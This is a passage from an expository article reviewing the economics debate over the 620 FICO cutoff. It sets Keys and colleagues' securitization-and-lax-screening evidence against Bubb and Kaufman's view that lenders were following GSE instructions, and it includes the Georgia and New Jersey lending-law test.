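Another possibility is that the GSEs attracted the best borrowers above 620 and left the weaker ones to subprime lenders. In the servicers' records, the number, terms and default rates of GSE-owned loans all changed smoothly across 620. When Keys and colleagues combined these loans with the low-documentation subprime loans, the gap in defaults remained. It also remained among subprime borrowers who had received terms as good as those in the prime market. They concluded that the GSEs bought few loans with scores near 620, especially low-documentation ones. This is hard to reconcile with Bubb and Kaufman's later finding that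 the GSEs owned more than half of all conforming loans at 600 to 619, though most of those may have had full documentation.

Borrowers might have raised their scores to get over the line. If they did so temporarily, for instance by paying down a credit card with borrowed money, their scores should have fallen again soon after they got the mortgage. Keys and colleagues tracked borrowers' scores after the loan and found that scores just above 620 were no more likely to fall within three months than those just below. To test the suggestion that lenders had chosen 620 for reasons unrelated to selling loans, they looked at Georgia and New Jersey, where new lending laws had temporarily made subprime loans hard to securitize.

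They also looked for the effect where it should not exist. At scores with no jump in the number of loans, the higher-scoring group defaulted less, as expected. Full-documentation loans had no jump in number at 620, and those just above the line defaulted less than those just below. The full-documentation test is among the more persuasive checks, because if lenders had examined every applicant below 620 more closely, whatever the paperwork, some effect might be expected among these loans too. That effect could still be small if closer examination turned up little in files that already proved income and assets.

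The paper relies on 620 partly because higher scores just above it predict fewer defaults while laxer screening predicts more, so higher scores cannot explain a rise in defaults. Keys and colleagues believed that at 660, the other threshold in the GSEs' guidelines, loans were harder to sell above the line than below it. Better scores and closer screening would then both lower defaults above 660, making it impossible to separate their effects. The number of loans also jumped by smaller amounts at other scores, including 600 for low-documentation loans in 2005 and 2006. Keys and colleagues did not claim to know why, but they mentioned a greater willingness to lend to risky borrowers and the changing use of underwriting software, which sorted applicants into bands of scores.

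The results also held for refinanced loans and after allowing for differences between states, lenders and pools. These checks make it unlikely that the gap in defaults is a statistical accident or the result of different loan terms. They do less to rule out the possibility that lenders screened more carefully below 620 for a reason other than the difficulty of selling the loan. Nearly all of them test whether the borrowers, loans or buyers differed at the cutoff, and lenders could have screened differently even if none of these did.

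### Full-documentation loans at 600

To use full-documentation loans as a comparison, Keys and colleagues needed a cutoff that mattered for such loans, and they chose 600. Fair Isaac advised that a person with a score below 600 probably had credit problems, and Fannie Mae's guidelines associated scores of 600 or less with high risk.

The number of full-documentation loans jumped at 600. Keys and colleagues put the increase at about 100 percent on average, but the estimates in their table range from 93 percent of the average count per score in 2001 to 209 percent in 2006, and all but the 2001 estimate exceed 100 percent. They found no significant rise in defaults, however. In the month-by-month calculation, loans just above 600 were slightly less likely to be in default than those just below, by at most 0.2 percentage points, compared with an average default rate of 4.54 percent. They concluded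 that lenders had little soft information left to collect once a borrower had proved income and assets, so less careful screening cost investors little.

The comparison is appealing because the supposed cause is present in both markets, while the supposed effect appears only in the one where theory predicts it. It also counts against the idea that a doubling of volume alone brings in worse borrowers. But the absence of an effect is less certain than the paper suggests. In the fitted curves, defaults rose at 600 in all six years, by between 0.5 and 1.8 points, though none of these yearly increases is significant at the usual level. Pooled across years, the increase was 1.0 point on an average of 5.8 percent, or 17 percent, which is inside the headline range for low-documentation loans. The jump for low-documentation loans at 620 was 1.9 points, and each estimate has a standard error of about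 0.6 points, so the 0.9-point difference between them could easily arise by chance. The case for a real contrast rests mainly on the month-by-month calculation, which separates the two markets much more clearly.

Interest rates complicate the comparison further. Keys and colleagues reported no difference in loan terms at 600 in a pooled test. But in their yearly estimates, full-documentation borrowers just above 600 paid lower interest rates than those just below in every year, and the difference is statistically clear from 2002 onward. The gap was 0.3 percentage points in 2005 and 0.4 in 2006. Lower payments are easier to keep up, so the lower rates could have offset some of the damage from laxer screening. Alternatively, lenders could have known something about these borrowers that justified the lower rates. For low-documentation loans at 620, the only such discount was a smaller one in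 2006, so the two cutoffs differ in more than the amount of paperwork.

### What the finding covers

Keys and colleagues concluded that easier securitization led lenders to screen less. In their view, securitization practices had not offset this by making originators keep more of the loans' default risk. If lenders had kept the right amount of risk where loans were easier to sell, default rates would have been equal on both sides of 620. Keys and colleagues also suggested that the effect might extend to other parts of the subprime market and to other kinds of securitized loans.

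Keys and colleagues did not claim to know how much screening would have been best. A lender that skips a check costing $600 and preventing $500 of losses does no harm overall, even though more of its loans default. The higher defaults above 620 might therefore reflect too little checking above the line or too much below it. They also declined to judge whether securitization had made people better or worse off. They regarded it as an important innovation that spreads risk, and criticised how lenders and investors practised it during the boom.

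Keys and colleagues also left open whether investors knew what they were buying. If loans just above 620 were riskier, their interest rates should have been higher, but rates were about the same on both sides of the cutoff, which Keys and colleagues called puzzling. Lenders may have accepted the extra defaults because the loans were easier to sell, and the two effects may have happened to cancel out in the interest rate. Investors may also have overlooked the difference, which would have been hard to exploit because each pool contained loans with many different scores.

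The gap at 620 also does not measure how much securitization contributed to the crisis. Average default rates on low-documentation loans rose from 4.9 percent for loans made in 2004 to 15.5 percent for those made in 2006. A decline in screening at every score, or a fall in house prices, would raise defaults on both sides of the cutoff without creating a jump. The method detects only a difference in screening between neighboring scores, so the total effect of securitization could be larger or smaller than that difference implies.

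The paper's warning about statistical models does not depend on the size of the effect. Lenders and rating agencies used hard information to predict defaults, based on earlier loans in which borrowers with higher scores were safer. Once a cutoff changes how lenders treat applicants, the relationship between score and default also changes, and near 620 it reversed. A model that was accurate when it was fitted can then mislead its users, even if every borrower's score is correct.

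Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Financial regulation and securitization*, used the same difference in ease of sale to compare types of lender. They found that the more heavily regulated lenders made worse loans, and suggested that lightly regulated lenders had more fragile finances and so more reason to avoid bad loans. Requiring mortgage brokers to have a stake in the outcome reduced the problem somewhat, as did a stronger risk department at the bank. Loans were also better in pools with more contributing lenders, perhaps because lenders' results were easier to compare. They concluded that market forces may have restrained lenders better than regulation had, and warned against stricter rules that fail to align lenders' interests with those of investors. The comparison depends on the same reading of 620 as the original paper. If lenders checked applicants below 620 more closely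 because underwriting software or a GSE told them to, the differences between the two types of lender could instead reflect how faithfully each followed those instructions.

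## The objection that lenders were following instructions, 2009 to 2011

In September 2009, Bubb and Kaufman published the first version of their reply to Keys and colleagues. They agreed that loans just above 620 defaulted more often than loans just below, and found the same pattern in a larger set of records, but they disputed the cause. In their August 2011 revision, they called the view they opposed the securitization rule-of-thumb theory. Under that theory, buyers of loans preferred scores of 620 and above, and lenders relaxed their screening of those applicants in response. Under their own origination rule-of-thumb theory, the GSEs used letters and software to tell lenders to check applicants below 620 more closely, whoever ended up owning the loan.

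Both theories start from the GSEs' letters of the 1990s. Keys and colleagues held that private-label buyers adopted the GSEs' advice to lenders as their own preference. Bubb and Kaufman wrote in a companion paper that, for this to be true, the advice must have had no direct effect on the lenders who received it, the GSEs must have ignored the 620 line in their own purchases, and private-label buyers must have adopted it even though the letters were not addressed to them. They found this implausible, and their argument has some force, although the rating agencies' use of 620 gave private-label buyers a separate reason to care about the line.

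### Lending rate times securitization rate

Keys and colleagues measured ease of sale by the chance that a potential borrower ends up with a sold loan. For that to happen, a lender must make the loan and then sell it, so the chance is a product:

Pr(loan made and sold) = Pr(loan made) × Pr(loan sold, if made) = lending rate × securitization rate

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which makes it easy to split a jump at 620 into its parts:

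jump in log(sold loans) = jump in log(lending rate) + jump in log(securitization rate)

The number of potential borrowers is about the same at 619 and 620, so a database of sold loans is enough to calculate the left side of this equation. The right side depends on the securitization rate, its only measure of the lender's stake in a loan. Calculating that rate requires the number of loans that lenders kept, which even a larger database of sold loans would not include.

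Bubb and Kaufman illustrated the problem by applying the method of Keys and colleagues to portfolio loans, which lenders keep. The number of these loans jumped at 620 by 0.342 log points (a log point is a difference of one in the natural logarithm), or 41 percent, and their default rate rose by 6.5 percentage points. The method would treat the jump in number as a jump in the chance that a lender would have to keep a loan, and so would imply that keeping loans makes lenders careless. The number jumped because lenders made more loans of every kind above 620.

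The loans that lenders kept also help test whether buyers' demand rose at 620. If it had, and lenders had made the same number of loans, lenders would have kept fewer. The rise in defaults among kept loans is weaker evidence, because a lender that expects to sell most of its loans may screen all of them carelessly.

### Why a careful lender might draw a line

Default risk changes gradually with the credit score, so the origination theory needs a reason why a sensible lender would change its conduct abruptly at one number. Bubb and Kaufman's explanation is that many checks, such as interviewing an applicant or opening a manual review, are either done or not done.

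In their model, a single lender with no one to sell its loans to faces many applicants who each want to borrow one unit of money. The score x runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of applicants with that score who would repay; the others would pay back nothing. The lender collects R, which is more than 1, from each borrower who repays. It can investigate any applicant at a cost of c. An investigation identifies a would-be defaulter with probability s and never wrongly flags someone who would repay.

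The lender's expected profit on an applicant with score x depends on what it does:

- Reject: 0
- Lend without investigating: Rx − 1
- Investigate, then lend unless a defaulter is exposed: Rx − 1 + (1 − x)s − c

The term (1 − x)s is the money an investigation saves, since a share 1 − x of applicants would default and the lender catches a fraction s of them. Investigating beats rejecting when x is at least (1 − s + c)/(R − s), and it beats lending blind when the saving exceeds c, which means x is below 1 − c/s. The lender therefore rejects applicants below the first threshold, investigates those from there up to the second, and lends to those at or above the second without investigating. The first threshold is lower than the second, so that some applicants are worth investigating, as long as c is less than (R − 1)s/R.

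If an investigation costs 2 percent of the loan (c = 0.02) and exposes half of the would-be defaulters (s = 0.5), the screening threshold is 1 − 0.02/0.5 = 0.96. If R is 1.10, the lending threshold is 0.52/0.60, or about 0.87. Of 1,000 applicants at the screening threshold, 40 would default. Just below the threshold, the lender investigates all 1,000 and turns away 20 of the 40, so 20 of the 980 borrowers default, or about 2 percent. Just above it, the lender lends to all 1,000 without investigating, and 40 default, or 4 percent.

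The default rate doubles between two nearly identical groups even though the lender keeps every loan and bears every loss. At the threshold, investigating 1,000 applicants costs 20 units and prevents the loss of 20 loans of one unit each, so the lender just breaks even. Above the threshold, it would lose money by investigating. A jump in defaults at a cutoff therefore doesn't prove that anyone had stopped caring about losses.

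Lenders with different costs would choose different thresholds, so the model alone does not explain why so many chose 620. Bubb and Kaufman attributed that to the GSEs, which had more data than any lender and could not have set a separate cutoff for each one. In the 2009 version, they added a reason for lenders to use the same cutoff as others. If most lenders investigate below 620, the applicants they turn away are worse risks than their scores suggest, and a lender that stopped investigating at 610 would be lending to them. The number of loans also jumps at 600, 660, 680 and 700, which could reflect several levels of investigation, each with its own cost. They considered 620 a useful but imperfect rule of thumb, and conceded that an ideal rule would weigh everything in the application, so that the cutoff differed from applicant to applicant and the number of loans rose smoothly with the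 score.

### Loans sold and loans kept, 2003 to 2007

Bubb and Kaufman used mortgage servicers' records to separate the lending rate from the securitization rate. Keys and colleagues had used the same records for a side check. Servicers collect payments whoever owns the loan, so their records include portfolio loans as well as those that the GSEs and private-label securitizers bought. The records covered over half of outstanding American mortgages. The sample for 2003 to 2007 contained 12.9 million conforming loans and 1.6 million jumbo loans on owner-occupied single-family homes. Just over half were refinancings.

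They counted a loan as in default if it was at least 61 days late at any point in its first 36 months, and as securitized if the lender sold it in that time. They estimated the jumps in these two rates by fitting sixth-order polynomials on each side of the cutoff, and reported similar results from straight lines fitted within ten points of it. Their estimates at 620 were as follows, with the jumps in loan numbers converted from log points to percentages.

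| Loans made 2003–2007 | Jump in number of loans (percent) | Default rate just below 620 (percent) | Jump in default rate (points) | Securitization rate just below 620 (percent) | Jump in securitization rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conforming | 36 | 23.2 | 3.3 | 93.5 | −0.6 |
| Jumbo | 84 | 31.2 | 3.4 | 80.7 | 2.0 |
| Low-documentation | 54 | 22.4 | 7.9 | 91.7 | −0.9 |
| Full-documentation | 34 | 25.2 | 0.9 | 93.4 | −0.4 |

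For conforming loans, the jump in sold loans at 620 came entirely from increased lending. Lenders made about a third more loans at 620 than just below it and sold a very slightly smaller share of them. The securitization theory is most likely to hold in the jumbo market, because the GSEs did not operate there, and the securitization rate for jumbo loans did rise by 2 percentage points. The number of jumbo loans more than doubled, from 1,530 at a score of 619 to 3,238 at 620, though the fitted jump is 84 percent.

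These differences barely change incentives for the invented lender whose extra check cost $300 and saved $500. Just below 620, a conforming lender kept 6.5 percent of its loans, so the check would have been worth $32.50 to it. Just above 620, it kept 7.1 percent, and the check would have been worth $35.50, so it had slightly more reason to be careful above the cutoff, where defaults were higher. In the jumbo market, the value of the check falls from $96.50 to $86.50 as the score passes 620. Only lenders whose check cost between those two amounts would have changed their behavior.

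Dividing the jump in defaults by the jump in the securitization rate, as a fuzzy design requires, leads to the same conclusion. For jumbo loans, 3.4 divided by 2.0 implies that each one-point rise in the chance of sale adds 1.7 points to the default rate. Going from keeping every loan to selling every loan would then add 170 points, which is impossible. For conforming loans the result is negative, which would mean that selling loans made them safer. Bubb and Kaufman argued that such a small change in the jumbo securitization rate could not plausibly have led lenders to double their lending.

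Results at 660 strengthen their case. The GSEs' letters also gave 660 as a cutoff for review, so the origination theory predicts a jump in defaults there too, and the servicers' records showed one. At 660, the number of conforming loans rose by 11 percent and their default rate rose by 2.1 percentage points from a base of 15.3 percent, while their securitization rate fell by only 0.2 points. The default rate on jumbo loans rose by 3.2 points from a base of 24.7 percent, with no clear change in the share sold.

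A flat securitization rate is good evidence that the lender's stake in its loans did not change at 620. It is weaker evidence about whether lenders or buyers set the cutoff. If buyers disliked scores below 620, and a mortgage company with no money of its own made only loans for which it already had a buyer, it would make fewer loans at 619 and still sell nearly all its loans on both sides of the cutoff. The buyers would have caused the jump in lending without changing the securitization rate. Even then, the lender's stake would have been the same on both sides, so the moral hazard explanation of the extra defaults would still lack the change in stake it requires.

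Keys and colleagues later objected that these samples mixed loans headed for the GSEs with loans headed for private-label buyers, and that how long a loan took to sell mattered as well as its chance of being sold. The low-documentation sample is closest to theirs, but the GSEs had bought about 59 percent of the loans in it.

### The jump in lending is too large for the model

Bubb and Kaufman used their model to explain why a cutoff could be rational, but they did not check whether the model could produce jumps as large as the ones they observed. The following calculation uses only their formulas and estimates, but it is not theirs.

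Just below the screening threshold, the lender lends to a share 1 − (1 − x)s of applicants. At the threshold (1 − x)s equals c, so the share is 1 − c. Just above the threshold the lender lends to everyone, so lending rises by c/(1 − c), regardless of how accurate the investigation is. In the example, the rise is 2 percent, from 980 loans to 1,000. For lending to double, an investigation would have to cost half as much as the loan.

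For some applicants to be worth investigating, c must be less than (R − 1)s/R. Since s is less than 1, this also means that lending rises by less than R − 1 at the line. A lender that earns 10 percent on each repaid loan would therefore increase its lending there by less than 10 percent, but the observed increases were 34 to 84 percent.

The model also fails when its figures are chosen to match the observed default rates. Suppose that 265 of every 1,000 conforming borrowers just above 620 would default, the rate in the servicers' records. Lenders would have to reject 43 applicants who would default to reach the 23.2 percent rate observed just below the line, leaving 222 defaults among 957 loans. Lending would then be about 4.5 percent higher above the line than below it, but the observed difference was 36 percent. The same calculation gives about 5 percent for jumbo loans and 11 percent for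 low-documentation loans.

Most of the people who got loans at 620 but would not have got them at 619 must therefore have been borrowers who would repay. Closer checking below the line seems to have stopped sound applicants along with unsound ones, which the model assumes does not happen. Some applicants may have given up when the lender asked for more documents. Some lenders may have treated a "refer" as a refusal, and Freddie Mac had complained in 1997 that lenders were treating the 620 line in much the same way. Borrowers may also have waited to apply until their scores reached the line. Bubb and Kaufman suggested this explanation for the unusually large number of loans at exactly 620 and 660 in 2008–2009.

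This evidence does not rule out the GSEs as the source of the 620 cutoff. But the model explains the jump in defaults much better than the jump in lending, and the moral hazard explanation has the same problem. If lenders had merely skipped a check for bad risks when borrowers scored above 620, the number of loans would have risen by a few percent, not by a third or more. Whichever theory is right, something else at 620 also widened access to credit.

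### Loans made after the private-label market closed

If private-label buyers alone had created the 620 cutoff, it should have disappeared when they left the market. In 2009, issuers sold only $60 billion of private-label securities, while lenders made about $1,800 billion of mortgages. Bubb and Kaufman therefore examined 3.4 million loans made between January 2008 and June 2009, following each for 18 months.

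The number of loans still jumped by 45 percent at 620 and by 23 percent at 660. Defaults rose by 0.7 percentage points at 620, on a rate of 13.4 percent, an increase only marginally distinguishable from chance. At 660 they rose by 1.8 points, on a rate of 7.1 percent. Lenders sold about 97 percent of their loans on both sides of each cutoff.

Fannie Mae's 2008 minimum score complicates this evidence, because Bubb and Kaufman do not give its initial level. If it was 620 from the beginning, a lender often had no buyer for a loan to an applicant at 619. The lender would have refused the applicant for the same kind of reason the securitization theory gives, but with a GSE as the buyer instead of private-label investors. The securitization rate would have stayed flat because lenders would not have made the loans they could not sell. If the first minimum was below 620, it could not have produced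 a jump at 620, and the later minimum can affect only later loans.

Their results for loans with government insurance largely avoid this problem. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) and the Veterans Administration (VA) insure or guarantee these mortgages, and Ginnie Mae, not Fannie Mae, dominates the market for securities backed by them. They made up a third of the 2008–2009 sample. Lenders sold 99.9 percent of those just below 620, so the securitization rate had almost no room to rise at the cutoff. Yet the number of loans jumped by 40 percent at 620, and their default rate rose by 0.9 percentage points. A lender could still have applied one minimum score to all its loans, whatever the buyer required, and the paper has no evidence on this.

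The cutoff at 660 also helps, because Fannie Mae's later minimum of 620 cannot explain a jump forty points higher. Among FHA and VA loans, defaults rose by 2.4 percentage points at 660, on a rate of 7.2 percent. The evidence on the number of loans is less secure, because the jump at 660 disappears without the cluster of loans at exactly that score.

Bubb and Kaufman also compared the jump in the number of loans at 620 with the size of the private-label market in each half-year from 1997 to 2010. Private-label securitizers' share of the mortgage market rose rapidly from 2004 to a peak of 39 percent in 2006, then fell to almost nothing after 2008. The jump kept growing after those buyers had left.

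The years before 2007 do not show which theory is right. The jump and the private-label market grew together, as Keys and colleagues would expect, whereas the GSEs' instructions dated from the mid-1990s and had produced only a small jump by 1997–2000. The origination theory can explain the growth if lenders adopted the software gradually, but Bubb and Kaufman have no yearly figures for its use at the cutoff. The early records are also thinner, and Bubb and Kaufman noted in the first version that those from 2003 and earlier were less representative of the country. The years after 2007 are strong evidence against the idea that the cutoff depended only on private-label buyers, but a minimum score could have enlarged the jump in those years. The FHA and VA loans are therefore better evidence than the growth of the jump over time.

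### Documentation as a result of screening

Keys and colleagues based their main estimates on low-documentation loans because lenders had more to find out about those borrowers. Bubb and Kaufman objected that asking for pay slips and bank statements is itself a form of screening. A researcher who tests whether screening changed at 620 on loans chosen by how much paperwork the lender required has therefore selected on the outcome. Statisticians call this posttreatment selection bias.

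In the servicers' records, the share of low-documentation loans jumps upward at both 620 and 660, which supports the concern. Low-documentation borrowers just above each cutoff therefore differ from those just below it. Bubb and Kaufman describe how this could happen. Some of the riskier applicants find it hard to prove their income, perhaps because it is irregular. Such an applicant has a good chance of getting a loan without proof above 620, where lenders are less cautious, but below 620 it becomes worth the trouble to supply it.

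An invented example shows the effect on default rates. Suppose lenders make the same 1,000 loans on each side of 620, and 244 of the borrowers will default either way. Below the line, 200 borrowers give low documentation and 44 of them default (22 percent), while the other 800 give full documentation and 200 default (25 percent). Above the line, 50 risky borrowers, 25 of whom will default, no longer have to prove their income. They join the low-documentation group, which now has 250 borrowers and 69 defaults (27.6 percent). A study of low-documentation loans would find a jump of 5.6 points, even though the same people borrowed and defaulted.

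In the actual records, low-documentation loans defaulted less often than full-documentation loans just below 620 (22 percent against 25 percent) and more often just above it (30 percent against 26 percent). Sorting of this kind would produce that reversal. But sorting alone would also have lowered the default rate among full-documentation loans above the line, as in the example, where it falls to 23.3 percent. The actual rate rose by 0.9 points. Sorting has probably exaggerated the 7.9-point jump for low-documentation loans, but it cannot account for the 3.3-point jump among conforming loans, which include both groups.

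The rise among full-documentation loans also conflicts with a check that Keys and colleagues had relied on. In their private-label records, the number of full-documentation loans did not jump at 620, and those just above the line defaulted less. In the servicers' records, the number jumped by 34 percent, and the loans defaulted slightly more. Both findings may be correct, because the samples differ in loan owners, years and loan purposes. The wider sample makes it harder to argue that the line mattered only for loans with little documentation.

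### Interest rates and loan terms at the line

Keys and colleagues had found no unusual jump at 620 in interest rates or other loan terms, and inferred that lenders offered the same loans on both sides. Bubb and Kaufman studied far more loans and detected small differences. Six months after the loan began, interest rates on conforming loans were 0.063 percentage points higher just above 620 than just below it. The difference was 0.052 points by a second measure that allowed for later changes in variable rates. In their companion paper, Bubb and Kaufman report a difference of 0.025 points, on an average rate of 6.62 percent.

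These differences suggest lenders noticed some added risk above the line but charged very little for it. On a $200,000 loan, 0.063 points comes to about $126 a year. If each additional default cost the $50,000 of the foreclosure example, a rise of 3.3 points in the default rate would cost $1,650 per loan, which would take a lender about 13 years of the higher rate to cover. Bubb and Kaufman thought the house price boom had led lenders to underestimate the eventual effect of checking less. Their explanation is reasonable for loans made in 2004, when a borrower in trouble could usually sell the house, but it also makes the interest rate a poor guide to what lenders knew about each applicant.

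Bubb and Kaufman found that other loan terms also changed just above 620. The share of interest-only loans, on which the borrower at first repays no principal, rose from 5.0 to 7.8 percent, and the share with adjustable rates rose from 23.6 to 26.4 percent. The ratio of debt payments to income rose by half a percentage point. Not every term became riskier, however. Fewer borrowers had loans whose balance could grow, and loan-to-value ratios were, if anything, slightly lower.

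In a sample of millions, almost any difference is statistically significant, so the size of these changes matters more. Even if interest-only loans defaulted 20 percentage points more often than others, the additional ones above 620 would raise the overall default rate by only about half a point. Loan terms can therefore explain a small part of the jump in defaults. The changes in terms matter mainly because they undermine the claim that loans on either side of the cutoff differed only in how carefully lenders had screened the borrower.

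### Wider credit without less care

Bubb and Kaufman also objected that if loans were easier to sell at 620, defaults could rise there just because lenders extended more credit. The marginal borrower, the last person a lender is willing to lend to, would then be a worse risk at 620 than at 619, even if lenders' interests matched investors' perfectly.

Suppose lenders make 100 loans at a score of 619, of which 5 percent default, and 210 loans at 620, of which 6 percent default. These figures resemble those of Keys and colleagues, who reported that the number of loans jumped by about 110 percent on average and the default rate by 10 to 25 percent. That makes 5 defaults at 619 and 12.6 at 620. If 100 of the borrowers at 620 are just like those at 619, the other 110 account for the remaining 7.6 defaults, a rate of 6.9 percent. Lenders may have checked applicants equally well at both scores and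 knowingly accepted somewhat riskier borrowers at 620. A researcher who sees only the two default rates cannot tell whether lenders did this or checked less carefully.

The servicers' records allow the same calculation. For every 100 conforming loans just below 620, there were about 136 just above. Defaults rose from 23.2 among the 100 to 36 among the 136, so the 36 added loans would have defaulted at a rate of about 36 percent. That is well above the rate for other borrowers at the line, but it is plausible, because people with the same score differ widely in income, savings and job security, and a lender that accepts more of them will also take riskier ones.

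Keys and colleagues answered that lenders would have charged such borrowers more. That answer assumes lenders priced the added risk, but the tiny differences in interest rates suggest they barely did. Full-documentation loans at 600 roughly doubled in number with no significant rise in defaults, which also counts against this explanation, but the fitted curves there were too imprecise to rule out a rise.

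The distinction matters for policy. If lenders were neglecting checks on borrowers above 620 that would have paid for themselves, requiring lenders to keep a share of each loan could make them careful again. If they were knowingly lending to riskier people because funding was easier to get, the requirement would reduce lending only to the extent that it made funding more expensive.

### How buyers could control lenders

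Bubb and Kaufman also reasoned that if Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could get lenders across the country to check applicants harder below a chosen score, then large buyers had some control over how the loans they bought were screened. The two companies exercised this control mostly through contracts. According to Bubb and Kaufman, staff at each company reviewed the file of every loan it bought until 1982, and random samples after that. The companies could also stop buying from a lender, as Fannie Mae did with the subprime lender New Century in March 2007. Because of their size, that threat carried more weight than it would have from a private-label securitizer.

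In 2009 they had argued that private-label buyers also protected themselves, by leaving more loans with the lender where careful screening mattered most. Their evidence was that the jumbo securitization rate jumped at 620 by 4.7 or 5.8 points, depending on the method. That sample covered home purchase loans, classified by who owned them after six months. On this reading, the difference in screening causes the difference in securitization. Lenders screen harder below 620, and buyers take fewer loans there so that lenders still have a reason to screen. In the 2011 sample, which included refinancings and counted sales over 36 months, the jump was 2 points.

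The formula in the 2009 model implies a much larger gap than either estimate. A buyer that cannot observe screening takes the following share of loans below the screening threshold, and all loans above it:

share bought = 1 − c/(R s (1 − x) x)

With the earlier figures of c = 0.02, s = 0.5 and R = 1.10, the buyer would take only about 5 percent of loans just below the threshold at 0.96. Private-label buyers actually took about 80 percent of jumbo loans just below 620. They either had other ways to enforce screening or did little to enforce it, and the small jump in the securitization rate is not enough to tell which.

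Doug McManus of Freddie Mac told Bubb and Kaufman in September 2009 that the GSEs audited a larger share of loans just below 620 than just above. This makes the two theories harder to tell apart. Closer audits by the buyer give a lender a reason to be careful, since it may have to take a loan back, even though the chance of selling the loan is the same. However, the share of conforming loans that lenders bought back did not change at 620.

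In the abstract of the version published in 2014, Bubb and Kaufman wrote that credit score cutoffs "cannot be used to learn about" the moral hazard effect of securitization, and that their analysis should move beliefs away from the conclusion that securitization had loosened screening. Anyone who drew that conclusion from the jump at 620 has good reason to hold it less firmly. But the objection does not show that lenders screened well, and in 2011 Bubb and Kaufman had called the extent of the effect an open question.

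## The Georgia and New Jersey lending laws as a test

To test whether the 620 line depended on loan sales, Keys and colleagues needed a period when loans became harder to sell but nothing else changed. They thought two state laws against predatory lending (abusive loans, often to poor or elderly borrowers) had created one. Counting in whole months, as Bubb and Kaufman later did, the original laws applied from October 2002 to February 2003 in Georgia and from December 2003 to May 2004 in New Jersey.

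### How the laws made buyers liable

American law ordinarily protects a good-faith buyer of a debt against most of the borrower's complaints about the original lender. The Georgia Fair Lending Act removed much of that protection. According to *Subprime in the Primetime* (2008), a review of such laws by the law firm Baker Donelson, the act counted buyers and servicers of loans as creditors, so a borrower could sue them as well as the original lender.

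If the family with the $200,000 mortgage had shown that their lender broke the act and won $1 million in punitive damages, the trust that owned the loan could have owed five times the loan's value. Rating agencies could estimate how many borrowers would default and what each default would cost, but the act set no limit on punitive damages. Moody's called the risk to mortgage securities "prohibitively high", according to National Mortgage News' *Citing GFLA, Moody's hikes scrutiny of liability*. Standard & Poor's concluded that neither a larger cushion against losses nor a different legal structure could protect investors. From February 1, 2003, it refused to rate deals containing loans that the act governed, as Inman News' *S&P to reject some Georgia loans* (2003) reported.

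Some buyers and lenders had pulled back before the Standard & Poor's decision. *Freddie Nixes Georgia High Cost Loans* (Robinson, 2002) reported that Freddie Mac announced new limits on its Georgia purchases within a week of the law taking effect. After the decision, several lenders reduced or stopped lending in the state, and sellers removed Georgia loans from pending deals. Georgia amended the act on March 7, five weeks after the ban began. The amendment almost eliminated buyers' liability and shrank the part of the market that the act covered, as Inside Mortgage Finance's *State Legislative Changes Could Get Georgia Subprime Mortgage Market Rolling Again* (2003) noted. Standard & Poor's still refused to rate loans made between October 1 and March 7, because the amendment did not apply to them.

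New Jersey's Home Ownership Security Act, which took effect on November 27, 2003, also made loan buyers liable, but the rating agencies reacted less severely. Fitch excluded only the most expensive category, "high-cost" loans, from its ratings, while Standard & Poor's at first also excluded "covered" loans, the category just below, according to National Mortgage News' *Fitch sizes up NJ law*. Standard & Poor's later agreed to rate covered home purchase loans, the New Jersey Department of Banking and Insurance reported. Keys and colleagues studied only home purchase loans, so some of the tightest restrictions, such as those on refinancings that paid cash to the borrower, did not affect their sample.

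New Jersey amended its law on July 6, 2004, according to a client alert by the law firm Reed Smith (2004). Bubb and Kaufman treated the original law as ending in May, so they counted June loans as made after the amendment, although the original law still applied to them. This error affects one of their twelve comparison months and would make any effect of the law slightly harder to detect.

### The smaller jump and the missing defaults

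Keys and colleagues reasoned that if lenders had their own reasons for drawing a line at 620, they would have kept using it whether or not loans were easy to sell, so the laws should have left the difference in screening unchanged. If the line existed because loans above 620 were easier to sell, the laws would have removed that advantage. Lenders would then have screened those loans more carefully, and the gap in defaults would have been smaller until the states amended the laws.

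They counted the low-documentation loans from the two states in private-label pools. When the laws were not in force, the number of loans jumped by 211.5 at a FICO score of 620. When they were in force, it jumped by 10.7, about 95 percent less. They concluded that the laws had practically eliminated the difference in ease of sale between loans just above and just below 620.

Keys and colleagues repeated their month-by-month calculation for defaults, using loans with scores of 615 to 624. While the laws were in force, loans just above 620 were about 4.3 percentage points less likely to be in default than those just below, on an average rate of 6.1 percent. Outside the law periods, the difference was only 0.3 points. Keys and colleagues emphasised that defaults above the line were higher, relative to those below it, when loans were easy to sell.

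They also compared the law periods with only the six months after each amendment. The relative rise in defaults above 620 appeared within those months, too soon for many borrowers to have raised their scores in response. Loans above 620 were then about 0.4 percentage points more likely to be in default than loans below it, against an average default rate of 4.2 percent. This gap is small, and this is the only version of the test in which the gap after the laws had the same sign as the national finding.

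All these default estimates are imprecise. The two states supplied about 8 percent of the monthly records in the national calculation, and the low default rate above 620 while the laws were in force is only borderline statistically significant. Those periods averaged 16 loans per score, so the comparison probably used a few hundred loans from them, of which only a few dozen would have defaulted.

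### How much of the 95 percent was the calendar

The fall in the number of loans looks much more solid, but it compares periods of very different lengths. The sample covers 144 months for the two states together, from 2001 to 2006, and the original laws applied in only about 11 of them. The counts appear to be totals for each period. The reported averages of 150 loans per score when the laws were not in force and 16 when they were imply about 45,000 and 4,700 loans, together 4.6 percent of the national low-documentation sample. If 150 were a yearly average, the two states would have supplied almost a quarter of the country's loans.

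The laws also applied early in the boom, when the jump at 620 was still small everywhere. The national jumps that Keys and colleagues estimated for each year give a baseline for what to expect if the laws had no effect. If each year's jump is spread evenly over its months, the jumps add up to about 427 loans for the months when the laws applied and about 8,955 for the other 133 months. The first sum is 95 percent smaller, so the two states could have shown the reported fall just by following the national pattern.

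This rough calculation assumes that the states were similar in size and that lending was even within each year. Measuring the jump as a percentage of the average number of loans per score avoids most of the problem of comparing periods of unequal length. The jump measured this way was 141 percent when the laws were not in force and 67 percent when they were. National figures for the same months would give 134 and 86 percent. The 67 percent estimate has a standard error of about 29 points, so its difference from 86 percent could easily be chance.

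Keys and colleagues had also compared the two states with Texas, where they reported a jump about twenty times as large as the one in Georgia and New Jersey while the laws were in force. That would be about 214 loans, half the national total for those months, so the Texas figure probably covers a longer period too. The laws may still have reduced the jump, but the 95 percent figure is poor evidence that they did.

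### Three replies

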